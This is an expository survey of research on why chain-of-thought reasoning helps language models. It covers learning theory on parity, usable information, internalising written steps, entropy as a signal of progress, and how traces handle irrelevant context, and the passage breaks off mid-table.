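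Wies, Levine and Shashua had already proved an exponential gap of this kind for recurrent networks, an older design that reads text one token at a time, in *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks* (2022). They also trained a standard transformer about the size of BERT, a language model from 2018. With 32-bit inputs, it learned nothing from answers alone in over two million training steps, but learned easily with intermediate labels. Their main theorem shows that a network can efficiently learn any problem in P if the training data include the output of each gate in a circuit for the problem. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, P includes problems that no efficient algorithm can learn from answers alone.

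The parity result applies only to some learning methods. Gaussian elimination, the school method for solving linear equations, finds the hidden positions from roughly d examples. Wies and colleagues note that their negative result covers gradient descent on the full data set, and that updates on small samples can learn parity from specially built starting weights. The theorems also assume that the training data includes the intermediate parities. Whoever writes these must already know the hidden positions, and the steps nearly reveal them. Reinforcement learning on final answers, as in DeepSeek's R1-Zero, has no such labels and presumably relies on steps the model learned from ordinary text.

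### What a worked example is worth

Altabaa, Montasser and Lafferty (2025), in *CoT Information*, measure how much a worked solution teaches compared with a bare answer. They treat learning as choosing among candidate procedures, each of which produces a trace and an answer for every question. For two candidates g and h,

I(g, h) = −log P(g and h give the same trace and the same answer)

where the probability is over random questions. The CoT information I(ε) is the smallest value of I between the correct procedure and any candidate that gets more than a fraction ε of the answers wrong. It therefore measures how easily traces expose the bad candidate that is hardest to catch.

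A bad candidate survives m worked examples with probability at most e^(−m·I(ε)). If N candidates are possible, then

m = (log N + log(1/δ)) / I(ε)

examples are enough to reach an error of at most ε with probability 1 − δ. With answers alone, the denominator is ε. Suppose there are a million candidates, and the bad ones give wrong answers to just over 1% of questions but write a different trace for half of them. For 99% confidence, a learner needs about 1,840 bare answers or 27 worked solutions.

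The formula predicted the results of small simulations well. The first task was to learn a simple machine that reads ten symbols, and the trace was the sequence of states the machine passed through. The formula predicted that traces would reduce the number of examples needed about 600-fold, and in the simulations they reduced it between 100- and 1,000-fold. On another task, the simulations showed about a fivefold reduction, close to the predicted sixfold. Revealing more of each trace helped, but with diminishing returns.

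I(ε) is never smaller than ε, so training on traces can't hurt as long as some candidate fits both the traces and the answers. If no candidate fits the traces, for example because people write solutions in a way the model can't reproduce, training the model to match them may give no guarantee about its answers, even when training on the answers alone could have worked.

CoT information doesn't explain the parity result, because the bare answers already contain enough information to identify the hidden positions. Two different parities disagree on half of all strings, so each answer eliminates about half of the remaining candidates, and fewer than 70 answers are enough to identify 32 hidden positions out of 64. Gradient descent still fails to extract this information. Worked steps can therefore help in two ways, by adding information to each example and by making the information usable for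 training.

Examples in a prompt can help too, without any change to the weights. *Unveiling the Statistical Foundations of Chain-of-Thought Prompting Methods* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies a model that has to infer its task from examples. In one prompt, the task is to double a country's telephone code. An example that gives only the answer 2 for the United States fits many rules, but one that first states that the code is 1 eliminates most of them.

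The error splits into a pretraining error, which comes from imperfect training, and a prompting error, which comes from uncertainty about the task. When the task is one of a finite set, the prompting error is at most a constant times e^(−λn), where λ here measures how much the traces for the right task differ from those for any task with different answers. The proof assumes independent examples and a task covered in pretraining.

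For a perfectly pretrained model, worked examples do at least as well as examples with only answers on average over tasks, but they can do much worse on a particular task. Hu and colleagues asked GPT-4 to add and subtract cities, where each city stands for its longitude. It scored 59.5% after examples with only answers and 81.5% when the examples also gave the longitudes. When the examples gave irrelevant demographic facts instead, it scored 2.5%.

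Their theory predicts that reasoning steps don't help a perfectly pretrained model when the prompt contains no examples, because the model's direct answer already equals the average over its reasoning traces. The gain that Kojima's group got by adding one sentence to the prompt must therefore come from imperfect pretraining, and missing links between distant facts are a plausible part of that imperfection.

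### From short problems to longer ones

A model that has learned a step can in principle repeat it as often as a problem requires. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) proves that gradient descent can teach a one-layer transformer to track objects through a series of moves, as with the five cups. Earlier theorems showed only that suitable weights exist for problems this hard.

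The length of problem a model can solve depends on what each line of its trace records. If a line gives the whole arrangement of the cups, exactly one shuffle leads from any arrangement to any other. According to the paper's theorem, a model trained on short problems of this type can solve far longer ones. If a line gives only the position of one cup, 24 of the 120 shuffles would move that cup from first place to third. The other matching shuffles draw the model's attention away from the relevant one, and it can solve problems only up to a constant multiple of the length it trained on.

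Self-training removes much of this limit. The model writes traces for problems twice as long as before, trains on those traces, and then doubles the length again. The experimental results match the theory, although both use a very simple network and artificial problems.

### Taking the steps away

These results concern how a model learns, so a critic can accept all of them and still ask why a trained model should write out its steps. If the steps only help with learning, it should be possible to remove them after training.

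In *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024) first trained models to write full traces. They then deleted tokens from the start of the traces, a few more at each stage, until the models went straight from question to answer.

| Model and task | Trained on answers only | Steps gradually removed | Writes the steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, 4-digit multiplication | 29% | 100% | 100% |
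| GPT-2 Small, 9-digit multiplication | 0% | 99% | 100% |
| GPT-2 Small, GSM8K | 13% | 30% | 41% |
| Mistral 7B, GSM8K | 38% | 51% | 68% |
| Phi-3 3.8B, GSM8K | 28% | 31% | 74% |

On 9-digit multiplication, the critic is right. The same small network scores 0% or 99% with no written steps, depending only on how it was trained. Weights for a direct answer existed all along, and training on answers alone didn't find them. (The model still writes the product digit by digit, so it does get several passes.)

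Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought*, prove that gradually removing the steps can work for parity. They start with the full tree of intermediate parities and delete one level at a time, and at each stage another layer of the network learns to compute one level. With 32 hidden bits, five stages and five layers are enough to produce the answer in one forward pass, and the number of training examples stays polynomial. The proof uses a simplified network whose attention pattern follows the levels of the tree. It also keeps blank positions where the steps used to be, and the network uses them as working space.

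One reply to the critic is that each level of reasoning the model stops writing out takes up a layer, so the depth limit returns once the layers run out. Deng and colleagues reached this kind of limit with 11-digit multiplication, where GPT-2 Small couldn't learn to work without any of the written trace. With part of the trace still written, it scored over 70% at four times the usual speed. In *The Depth Ceiling* (2026), gradually removing the written steps taught a 1.6-million-parameter model to plan routes without writing, but it did so perfectly only on simpler graphs, with traces of up to six steps. A later method called CODI trains a hidden sequence to match a written trace. *SIM-CoT* (2025) reports that CODI narrows the gap with written steps, but that its fixed length suits longer chains poorly.

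Another reply is that a model answering directly may have to practise many more jumps. The artificial worlds of Prystawski's group each have 100 links but 4,950 pairs of variables. A model that knows the links can write out the steps from one variable to another, whereas direct answers may need separate training for many of the pairs. Multiplication repeats one procedure, so practice on one problem helps with the next. Word problems combine operations in new ways. On these, gradual removal of the written steps recovered 13 of the 30 percentage points that the steps add for Mistral 7B, and only 3 of 46 for Phi-3. This fits the reply, though with only two tasks, we can't rule out that a better training schedule would have recovered more.

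## The view that written steps add usable information

That a trace can't bring in new evidence about the answer follows from a theorem of information theory, the data-processing inequality: no processing of a signal can increase the information it holds about something else. If X is the question, Y the correct answer and t any procedure, then

I(t(X); Y) ≤ I(X; Y)

where I is mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one quantity reduces the uncertainty about another. The model's random choices among tokens don't get around this limit, because they have no connection with the answer. Yet a model can give "7" a low probability just after reading the baker's problem and a probability close to 1 after three lines of its own arithmetic.

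Sometimes written steps cannot supply the missing information. Suppose a student works out 2 × (2 + 3) and gets 7. The student may have multiplied only the first number in the brackets (2 × 2 + 3) or added all three numbers (2 + 2 + 3). *Probe Before You Preach* (2026), a paper on diagnosing misconceptions in school algebra, proves that a reasoning trace written from only the exercise and the student's answer carries no information about which mistake the student made. Only new evidence helps, such as the student's working or a second answer.

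The baker's problem is different because its answer follows from the text. The written steps reduce uncertainty only for a reader that hasn't done the computation, and Shannon's theory doesn't account for such a reader.

### Information for a limited reader

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define information relative to what a reader can do. Let V be the set of prediction rules the reader can use. Each rule f takes some side information x and gives a probability to every possible y. The reader's uncertainty is the average surprise under the best rule in the set, and usable information is the amount by which x reduces it:

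H_V(Y | X) = smallest average of −log f[x](y), over all f in V

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | nothing) − H_V(Y | X)

If V contains every possible rule, this is ordinary mutual information. If V is smaller, processing can increase it. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message whose public key is known. Anyone with unlimited computing power could recover the plain text, so both versions hold the same Shannon information about the message's topic. But a program that can only analyse ordinary language learns a great deal about the topic from the plain text and almost nothing from the encrypted version, so decryption creates usable information.

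For chain of thought, the natural choice of V is whatever a single forward pass can compute, and writing the trace plays the part of decryption. (The CoT information of the previous section is a different quantity, which measures what worked solutions teach a model during training.)

Xu and colleagues' definition requires that the reader can always ignore the side information, so usable information is never negative. But a trained model is one fixed rule and can't always ignore text in its context. A bad trace can therefore make the right answer less likely, and gains measured on real models are sometimes negative.

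The same puzzle arises outside traces. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, give the example of AlphaZero, a program that learned board games from the rules alone and became better than any human. The rules and the learning algorithm are both short, so classical theory implies that the network's weights contain almost no information. Finzi and colleagues conclude that the amount of information in an object depends on the observer's computing power.

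### Short answers that take long to compute

Algorithmic information theory distinguishes how long an answer's description is from how much work it takes to find the answer. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A million coin tosses have high complexity because no program is much shorter than the list of results, but a program containing the list prints it almost at once. Logical depth, which Charles Bennett introduced in 1988, is roughly the time that programs of nearly the shortest length take to print the string.

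In *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?* (2012), Bennett calls an object "ambitious" if it sets off a long computation when given to a computer as input. Such objects "do not contain evidence of it actually having been done". A hard question is ambitious, and a worked solution contains the evidence that the question lacks. Bennett also proved that no fast deterministic process can turn a shallow object into a deep one, meaning one that contains evidence of a long computation.

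*Time-for-Accuracy* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies logical depth to chain of thought. Logical depth doesn't fit a single short answer well, because "print 7" is among the shortest programs and runs immediately. It fits a whole class of questions better, because a table of all the answers would be very long, while a short program that works them out needs time. Wang and colleagues therefore assume that the model follows a reusable procedure and hasn't memorised a large share of the answers.

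Wang and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to add up lists of small integers, with 500 lists of each length. Its direct answers were right 34.4% of the time for lists of four numbers and 1.2% for lists of 32. When it wrote out every running total, it got 100% right for lists of four and 57.6% for lists of 32, with badly formatted traces counted as wrong. When they gave it the first four running totals for lists of 32 and forbade further steps, it got none of 288 right.

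They interpret this as a jump in accuracy once the model is allowed enough steps to cover the depth of the task. But their main results for the longest lists include no step counts between four and the full 32, so the rise may be gradual. A single pass can in principle add a whole list in parallel, so the low scores show only what this model had learned to do in one pass.

### Six bits in two steps

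Usable information is an average over many questions, but the same idea gives a score for one step in one trace. Gonzàlez I Català, Montañez and colleagues (2026), in *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption*, define the gain of a step as

gain = log (probability of the right answer after the step ÷ probability before it)

Suppose someone has hidden a coin on one square of a chessboard, and a riddle gives enough clues to work out which. The model can't combine the clues in one pass, so at first it gives all 64 squares equal probability.

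| Text so far | Probability of the right square | Gain of the latest step |
|---|---|---|
| (the riddle alone) | 1/64 | |
| "The first two clues put the coin in a corner." | 1/4 | log₂ 16 = 4 bits |
| "The last clue rules out every corner but h1." | 1 | log₂ 4 = 2 bits |

The gains add up to 6 bits, which is all of the initial uncertainty (log₂ 64). Measured in percentage points, the ranking of the two steps reverses, because the first raises the probability by 23 points and the second by 75. Bits are a better measure of each step's contribution, since the first step eliminates 60 squares and the second only three.

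### Facts recalled from the weights

The riddle can be solved from its text alone. Other questions require facts stored only in the model's weights. Writing down such a fact adds information that the question lacks, but it adds nothing to the question and the weights combined, so the data-processing inequality still holds.

*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) gives the example of a model that learns "Russ's spouse is Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing" from separate texts. To answer where Russ's spouse was born, the model has to produce Hay as the result of one lookup and then use Hay as the starting point of another. The paper's hypothesis is that the internal form a name takes as a result doesn't work as a starting point. Once the model writes "Hay", the name enters the next pass as an ordinary word, and the second lookup is the one the model learned in training.

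The evidence from 2024 fits this view. According to *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (2024), without writing its steps, Claude 3.5 Sonnet could combine two facts it knew in only 6.1% of cases, even when the prompt told it to identify the bridge internally. When it wrote its steps and still failed, it had written the wrong bridge in 96% of cases. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) describes the gap as persistent and cites studies in which the network found the bridge but its higher layers often didn't use it.

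Reasoning also improves recall on questions that need only one fact and so have nothing to break into steps. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) asked three models 2,000 mostly single-fact questions with thinking switched on or off, and sampled up to 100 answers to each. Thinking let the models answer questions they had missed in 100 direct attempts.

To find out why, Gekhman and colleagues extracted the facts from Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning traces, removed any statement that gave away the answer, and gave the rest to the same model with thinking turned off. When asked directly for the tenth king of Nepal, the model named the wrong man. It answered correctly when given the list of facts about the other kings, but not when given meaningless text of similar length. On both sets of questions, a short list of facts recovered most of the gain over many attempts.

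On single attempts, though, the content of the traces mattered less. Gekhman and colleagues replaced each trace with "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy rose from 20.6% to 26.2% on one set of questions and from 45.7% to 55.4% on the other, while ordinary traces gave about 28% and 57%. Most of the improvement from ordinary traces therefore didn't require recalled facts.

A recalled fact can also be false. Gekhman and colleagues used web search to help check the facts in every trace. On the harder set, 41.4% of traces with only true facts led to a correct answer, compared with 26.4% of those with at least one false fact. On the easier set, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%. Hard questions produce both false facts and wrong answers, which exaggerates the difference. When traces for the same question were compared, those with only true facts still did better, but by much less,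 and part of the remaining difference could be noise in the estimates.

Models trained to reason about mathematics may not be very good at this kind of recall. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, found that prompting reasoning models to think step by step still improved their recall, though it no longer helped with mathematics. When they rewarded a model for correct answers to trivia questions, its score on such questions rose by 9.9%.

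Chain of thought may help more when it supplies content that the question lacks. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Better Chain-of-Thought*, tested four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on nine datasets. For each reasoning trace, they measured how much seeing the question helped a model predict the trace's words. Mathematical traces were the least predictable from the question, and mathematics gained most from chain of thought. Commonsense traces were the most predictable, and commonsense questions gained least.

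This supports the account only loosely. The measure doesn't involve the answer, so an off-topic trace would also count as rich in new content. It also doesn't distinguish recall from calculation. In the baker's problem, the recalled fact "a dozen is 12" and the calculated result "60 rolls" are both absent from the question, so both count as new. Li and colleagues also found that chain of thought helps more on hard problems, which were more common in the mathematical datasets.

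### Measuring what each step adds

Ton, Taufiq and Liu (2024), in *Understanding Chain-of-Thought in LLMs through Information Theory*, turned the gain of a step into a test for faulty reasoning. They fine-tune a separate model, the supervisor, to predict the correct answer from the first part of a trace. If Y is the correct answer and X_j the trace up to step j, then

information gain of step j = average log p(Y | X_j) − average log p(Y | X_{j−1})

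The theorem concerns a model that reaches a step it never learned to do. If the model then produces results that are statistically independent of the correct ones, neither that step nor any later one adds information about the correct answer. The information gain should therefore drop to zero at the first such step, and researchers can detect this without labeling steps by hand.

They tested this on three kinds of data. In the first, Llama-3-8B computed 3x, 2y and 3x + 2y for numbers below 100,000, and usually got the last one wrong. In the second, GPT-4 worked through GSM8K problems and got every multiplication wrong, as instructed. The third was PRM800K, a collection of solutions to competition problems, with each step labelled by people.

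| Data | Average gain, correct steps | Average gain, faulty steps | Faulty steps caught | Correct steps flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sums by Llama-3-8B | 0.67 and 0.24 | 0.03 | 51% | 2% |
| GSM8K with wrong multiplication | 0.99 to 1.06 | 0.03 | 95% | 62% |
| PRM800K | 0.17 | 0.06 | 84% | 37% |

On average, information gain identifies the faulty step. The usual alternative is a classifier that estimates, after each step, whether the final answer will be right. Llama-3-8B failed mainly when one number was large and the other small, so the classifier could predict failure from the question and gave the same estimate after every step. Information gain avoids this problem, but it is much less reliable for judging single steps, and it flagged more than a third of the correct steps in PRM800K as faulty. The classifier missed more faults there but raised only half as many false alarms.

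A low gain can mean either that the step is wrong or that the supervisor could have taken it unaided. If the supervisor can already add 3x and 2y, a correct sum gives it little new information. The gain therefore depends on the supervisor's abilities, as the definition of usable information implies, and the supervisor is a different model from the one that wrote the trace.

*Think or Not?* (2025) does without a second model. After each paragraph of a trace it inserts a request for the final answer and records the probability the model gives to each option. From these it computes the entropy, which is the model's average uncertainty over the options. In reasoning models such as QwQ-32B, entropy fell along the traces that ended in correct answers, and the correct option became more likely. (The paper's formula for this second quantity has the ratio upside down, so a rise comes out as a negative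 gain.)

Even before the first step, entropy was lower on questions that the models went on to answer correctly than on those they got wrong, especially where the question tested knowledge. On a set of true-or-false logic problems, entropy rose before it fell. When the experimenters stopped QwQ-32B as soon as its entropy dropped below a threshold, it used half as many tokens over six benchmarks and was about 1% more accurate. This means that much of each full trace came after the model was ready to answer.

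*ERR+* (2026) reports a similar pattern on the 2024 AIME, where uncertainty about the next token falls more sharply in correct traces than in incorrect ones.

### Confidence and truth

Entropy depends on the model's probabilities, not on which answer is correct. Suppose a model starts at 50% on a yes-or-no question. If a step raises the probability of the right answer to 90%, entropy falls from 1 bit to 0.47. If the step lowers that probability to 10%, entropy falls by the same amount. The gain, as Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues define it, is +0.85 bits in the first case and −2.3 bits in the second.

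Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues tested how often certainty and accuracy increase together in sixteen models. At points along each reasoning trace, they correlated the entropy of the model's answer with the surprisal of the correct answer. A correlation near 1 means that the correct answer becomes more probable as the model becomes more certain.

On GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B scored −0.32 when trained only on raw text and 0.76 after instruction training. Gemma-2-9B went from −0.30 to 0.64. Qwen2.5-14B was an exception, scoring 0.78 before any instruction training. The paper's explanation is that training on raw text teaches a model to write predictable continuations, whereas training on correct solutions ties predictability to correctness.

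That correlation can reverse on harder problems. For a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, it was 0.80 on GSM8K but −0.77 on competition algebra, where growing certainty usually went with a falling probability of the right answer. For the instruction-trained Qwen2.5-14B, it was still 0.73 on the same algebra problems. Falling entropy is therefore decent evidence of progress on problems a model can solve, but misleading on problems that are too hard for it.

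A similar problem occurs when models recall facts. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) describes a trace in which gpt-oss-20b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, made up details and, based on them, went from "maybe in 2005" to "I am fairly sure it's 2005", which was wrong. In *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026), vision-language models reasoned and answered several times in one conversation. After a single round, they repeated their earlier answer with near certainty and were no more accurate. *Multiple Choice Questions* (2025) finds that reasoning raises confidence most when the answer is wrong.

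Moore, Roberts and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning Beyond Bias*, found something similar in the letters that Llama 3.1 8B chose on a multiple-choice test. The model's built-in leanings among A, B, C and D explained 68% of the variation in its choices when it answered directly and 93% when it wrote up to 100 tokens first. Oddly, it tended to avoid the letters that those leanings favoured. The researchers suspect that the written steps reinforce the model's initial inclination.

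There is good evidence for this view. In *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) compared six reasoning models with non-reasoning counterparts on six datasets. In 33 of the 36 comparisons, the reasoning model's stated confidence matched its accuracy better, and the match improved as the reasoning trace went on. They attribute the improvement to habits such as trying another approach and backtracking.

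These results conflict less than they seem to. A model can check a sum by calculating it another way, and reasoning models have learned to do this. But they can check a half-remembered date only by recalling more from the same weights.

### A gain without a mechanism

Even when a model's confidence and accuracy rise together, a gain in usable information doesn't explain why a trace helped. Researchers who study written explanations met this problem before reasoning models existed. *RORA* (2024) points out that an explanation can score very high on usable information just by restating the answer. *REV* (2022) addresses this by counting only the information an explanation adds to a sentence that combines the question and answer, such as "The baker fills 7 bags."

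The last line of a trace nearly always states the answer, so it can show a large gain in usable information even if the model had already computed the answer before writing anything. Experiments that change the earlier steps are needed to test whether the answer depends on them.

The measure also doesn't distinguish between the explanations in the previous two sections. The reader is limited with the five cups because one pass has too few layers, and with the snow and the half-empty classrooms because no training text connected the two. A trace raises usable information in both cases, possibly by the same number of bits. But a deeper network would make the trace unnecessary only with the cups, and different training text would do so only with the snow.

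## The view that written steps filter out irrelevant content

According to the filtering account, writing out steps makes it easier for a model to ignore irrelevant details, such as the age of the oven in a word problem about a baker. Each step needs only a few earlier tokens and produces a short result that later steps can use without going back to those details.

A model can't easily ignore irrelevant text completely, because the usual attention formula gives a weight above zero to every position the model can read. Suppose a relevant token gets 100 times the weight of any irrelevant one. Among 20 irrelevant tokens, it has 100/120 of the total weight, or 83%, but among 1,000 it has 9%. A trace makes the text longer, so it can help only if it increases the weight of relevant tokens relative to irrelevant ones at each step.

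### One relevant bit at a time

Wen, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *From Sparse Dependence to Sparse Attention*, tested this idea on parity, the task of telling whether k hidden bits out of n contain an odd number of 1s. They chose it because much reasoning involves finding a few key variables among many irrelevant ones. Their traces take in the hidden bits one at a time:

next token = current token ⊕ one hidden bit

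where ⊕ gives 0 if the two are equal and 1 if they differ. If bits 1, 2 and 4 count and the input is 0 1 0 1 0, the model writes 0, then 1, then the answer, 0. This is the sparse-dependence assumption: each new token depends on the token before it and exactly one other position, however long the input is.

Wen and colleagues prove three theorems about a simplified transformer:

- A one-layer network can compute the parity without a trace, so depth isn't the obstacle.
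- If such a network trains without traces and goes through its data a fixed number of times, it needs a number of examples exponential in k to do better than guessing. The proof limits the memory available during training to less than about nk bits, too little to store what the examples reveal about the hidden positions.
- With traces, roughly n examples and a constant number of gradient updates are enough for perfect accuracy. At each step, attention then puts all its weight on the one relevant bit, to within 1/n⁸.

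The third proof shows how the filter forms. Attention starts out spread evenly over the text. Given the current token of the trace, only one input bit correlates with the next token, so the first update strengthens the network's response to that bit. The second update concentrates attention on it, and the network learns the ⊕ rule in the third. Without a trace, no single bit correlates with the answer when k is above 1, so training can't focus attention in this way.

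The theorems apply to very long inputs. The positive results require k to lie between about n/log⁵ n and n/log⁴ n, and with natural logarithms the upper limit doesn't reach 1 until n is around 5,500. The experiments used standard transformers on shorter inputs. On 30 bits, the number of examples needed without traces grew exponentially as k rose from 1 to 4. On 100 bits, a one-layer model with traces learned the task for k from 20 to 100, but without traces it failed to learn the task within 10 million examples when k was 4 or more. In a trained model, each token of the trace attended mainly to the hidden bit it needed.

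The relevant bit also has to be in a predictable place. In *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (2026), a transformer learned parities on 100 bits from traces that went through the hidden bits either in one fixed order or in a new random order each time. The number of examples needed hardly depended on k when the order was fixed, but grew almost in proportion to k when it was random. *Transformers with RL or SFT Provably Learn Sparse Boolean Functions, But Differently* (2025) extends the theory from parity to other functions of a few hidden bits.

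Networks can also learn to filter without writing anything. On parity, traces mainly help them learn faster which bits matter. Wen and colleagues trained models without traces on the parity of 6 hidden bits out of 20, repeating the same 10,000 examples up to 1,000 times. Nearly all of them reached perfect accuracy, though models with traces needed only five passes. In a similar run with 50,000 examples, accuracy stayed flat for a long time while attention slowly became more concentrated, then jumped to 100%. Models without traces also solved parity in 15 of 18 runs when He and colleagues gave them dense supervision, meaning training targets at intermediate steps as well as at the answer.

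To check this on real text, Wen and colleagues measured how concentrated a model's attention is when it reads GSM8K problems. At position i, they divide the entropy of the attention weights by log i, so that 0 means all the weight is on one position and 1 means it is spread evenly. For each attention head, they take the lowest value in the text and average it over the problems. By this measure, Qwen2-7B's attention was more concentrated when the question came with a worked solution than when it came with only the answer. On the worked solutions, attention was even more concentrated in Qwen2-Math-7B, which was trained further on mathematics.

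This is weak evidence for filtering. The model read solutions from the data set rather than writing its own. A worked solution is also longer than a bare answer, and a measure that keeps only the lowest value tends to be lower for longer texts. The attention could also be concentrated on the wrong token.

### Fewer plausible next words

Written steps might also filter the output, by ruling out continuations that don't fit. Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *How Chain-of-Thought Works?*, suggest that chain of thought acts as a "decoding space pruner", which narrows the set of plausible next tokens. They tested six Llama and Gemma models, with 2 to 70 billion parameters, on nine datasets of arithmetic, commonsense and symbolic problems. Each prompt contained four examples, with or without written steps.

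Yang, Zhao and colleagues first looked at the text the models wrote. The models took words for order and actions, such as "before" and "add", mostly from the examples, and in arithmetic they took many of the numbers from the question. The researchers then counted how often the output followed a template of quantities, an operation, a result and "the answer is". On GSM8K, prompts that led to more template-following also led to higher accuracy. The correlations ranged from 0.75 to 0.92 across five models and were statistically significant in four.

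The prompts differed because the researchers borrowed some from other datasets, including one about sports. A sports prompt is a poor guide to both the format of an arithmetic solution and the arithmetic itself, so the correlation doesn't establish which of the two matters.

The probabilities fit the pruning idea better, but they also fit other explanations. With written steps, the models gave higher probability to the words of the phrase "answer is …". On three datasets with a fixed set of answers, the models were also less uncertain about the next token, and their uncertainty was lower for correct answers than for wrong ones. But after "3 + 2 = 5. So the answer is", hardly anything except "5" makes sense, so every explanation of chain of thought predicts a narrow choice at that point, with or without filtering.

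The results for neuron activity were mixed. On AQuA, a set of multiple-choice mathematics problems, Llama 3.1 70B had an average of about 790,000 active neurons with written steps and 820,000 without. In the last third of the layers, fewer neurons were active with written steps on open-ended tasks such as GSM8K, but more were active on tasks with fixed options. Yang, Zhao and colleagues suggest that the model evaluates all the options when they are fixed. They describe their evidence as correlational.

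### Adding a sentence and taking it out

A more direct test is to add irrelevant text and see whether the trace leaves it out. In *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) took 100 fairly easy GSM8K problems and made many variants of each by adding one irrelevant sentence. One problem asks how much Maria spends on soap in a year if she buys an $8 bar every two months. The model correctly worked out 8 × 12 ÷ 2 = 48. When the problem also mentioned that a neighbour buys shampoo every 10 months, the model left out the division and answered 96.

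With chain-of-thought prompting, the accuracy of OpenAI's code-davinci-002 fell from 95% to 72.4% when an irrelevant sentence was added to the problems. The model solved every variation of only 6 of the 100 problems. Accuracy was lower when the added sentence was on the same topic as the problem (63.1%) than when it was on another topic (80.7%). Telling the model that it could ignore irrelevant information raised overall accuracy to 77.8%. When Shi and colleagues sampled 20 traces per problem, at least one reached the right answer 99.7% of the time, so the model could usually solve the problem but didn't do so reliably.

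These results show that writing out steps doesn't guarantee that a model will ignore irrelevant content. They can't show whether a model ignores it better when it writes steps than when it answers directly, because every method compared had the model write steps or a program.

Weston and Sukhbaatar (2023), in *System 2 Attention (is something you might need too)*, separated filtering from solving by having LLaMA-2-70B-chat first rewrite the prompt without the irrelevant parts, then answer using only the rewritten version. One set of prompts combined trivia questions with the user's opinion, such as "I think the answer is Johnny Depp but I'm really not sure."

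| What the model received | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| The question with the opinion | 62.8% |
| The same, with an instruction to answer without bias | 71.7% |
| The original prompt followed by the rewritten one | 74.5% |
| Only the rewritten prompt | 80.3% |
| The question without any opinion | 82.0% |

Rewriting the prompt recovered nearly all of the loss, but it recovered less when the original prompt stayed in view, as it always does in ordinary chain of thought. Adding "Let's think step by step" to the trivia questions didn't help. On Shi's word problems with an irrelevant sentence on the same topic, rewriting raised accuracy from 51.7% to 61.3%. The model wrote out its steps in both conditions, so removing the irrelevant content gave a benefit that the steps had not.

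Rewriting a long prompt helps partly because the result is shorter. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, padded multiple-choice questions to 30,000 tokens with unrelated essays. Llama-3.1-8B could still recite 970 of 1,000 questions exactly, yet its accuracy fell by 24.2%. Performance also dropped when the padding was blank space, and even when the researchers blocked all attention to it. *The First Drop of Ink* (2026) finds that removing some of the distracting passages from a long prompt helps mostly because the prompt gets shorter. A trace can't help by shortening the context unless something deletes the original text.

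### Traces that pick up the clutter

Reasoning models write much longer traces than the models of 2023, which gives them more room to check what is relevant. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) tested seven of them on eleven datasets, adding a random document, a random chat or a passage written to resemble the question without helping to answer it. Passages of this last kind lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's average score from 77.8 to 48.0. Its score fell from 84.0 to 33.0 on MultihopRAG, where a model combines facts from several documents, but only from 87.7 to 83.2 on the 2025 AIME.

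Traces grew longer and accuracy fell as distractors became more similar to the question. Longer distractors didn't lead to longer traces, so the models probably used the extra tokens on text that looked relevant. However, this comparison pools all three kinds of distractor, and the passages written to mislead are presumably among the most similar, so some of the effect may come from how misleading they are. Lee and colleagues also don't compare traces with direct answers, whose accuracy might have fallen even more.

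One study examined attention using simple questions from *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) that were padded with irrelevant numbers. Qwen3-4B paid much more attention to those numbers when it got the answer wrong. This doesn't prove that the attention caused the errors, because a model may also attend to a distractor to dismiss it.

*Understanding the Effects of Distractors on Reasoning Vision-Language Models* (2025) comes closer to a causal test. In models that reason about images, accuracy rose when the experimenters blocked the final answer from attending to the parts of the trace that described irrelevant objects, and fell when they blocked the parts about the relevant object. The trace had kept irrelevant content from the image, and the answer was using it. *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?* (2026) finds that models trained to reason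 generally mention distractors more often than the models they were built from, and that these mentions occur mostly in wrong answers.

Training can improve how well models filter out irrelevant content. Lee and colleagues rewarded Qwen3-4B for quoting the helpful source in its trace as well as for answering correctly. Its average score with misleading passages rose from 24.6 to 33.4, compared with 31.5 when they rewarded only correct answers, and fewer of its traces followed the distractors. It seems that a model can learn to filter in its traces, but writing steps doesn't automatically make it do so.

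### Better judgement or more caution

*MuSeToM* (Chan, Chung and colleagues, November 2026) tests whether models can tell good evidence from merely noticeable evidence. In one story, Noor believes that her cappuccino contains oat milk. Tasting almond in the foam gives her reason to change her mind, but just seeing a carton of almond milk nearby does not. Some versions add a second, distracting cue.

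For these versions, Chan and colleagues compared chain-of-thought prompts with direct ones in eight models. They define the filtering gain as the change in how often a model rejects insufficient evidence minus the change in how often it accepts sufficient evidence. Under this formula, even a model that simply becomes more reluctant to say that a belief should change gets a high score. Adding the two changes better indicates whether the model has improved at telling sufficient evidence from insufficient evidence.

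| Model | Sufficient evidence accepted | Insufficient evidence rejected | Filtering gain | Sum of the changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Medium | −13.7 | +10.2 | +23.9 | −3.5 |
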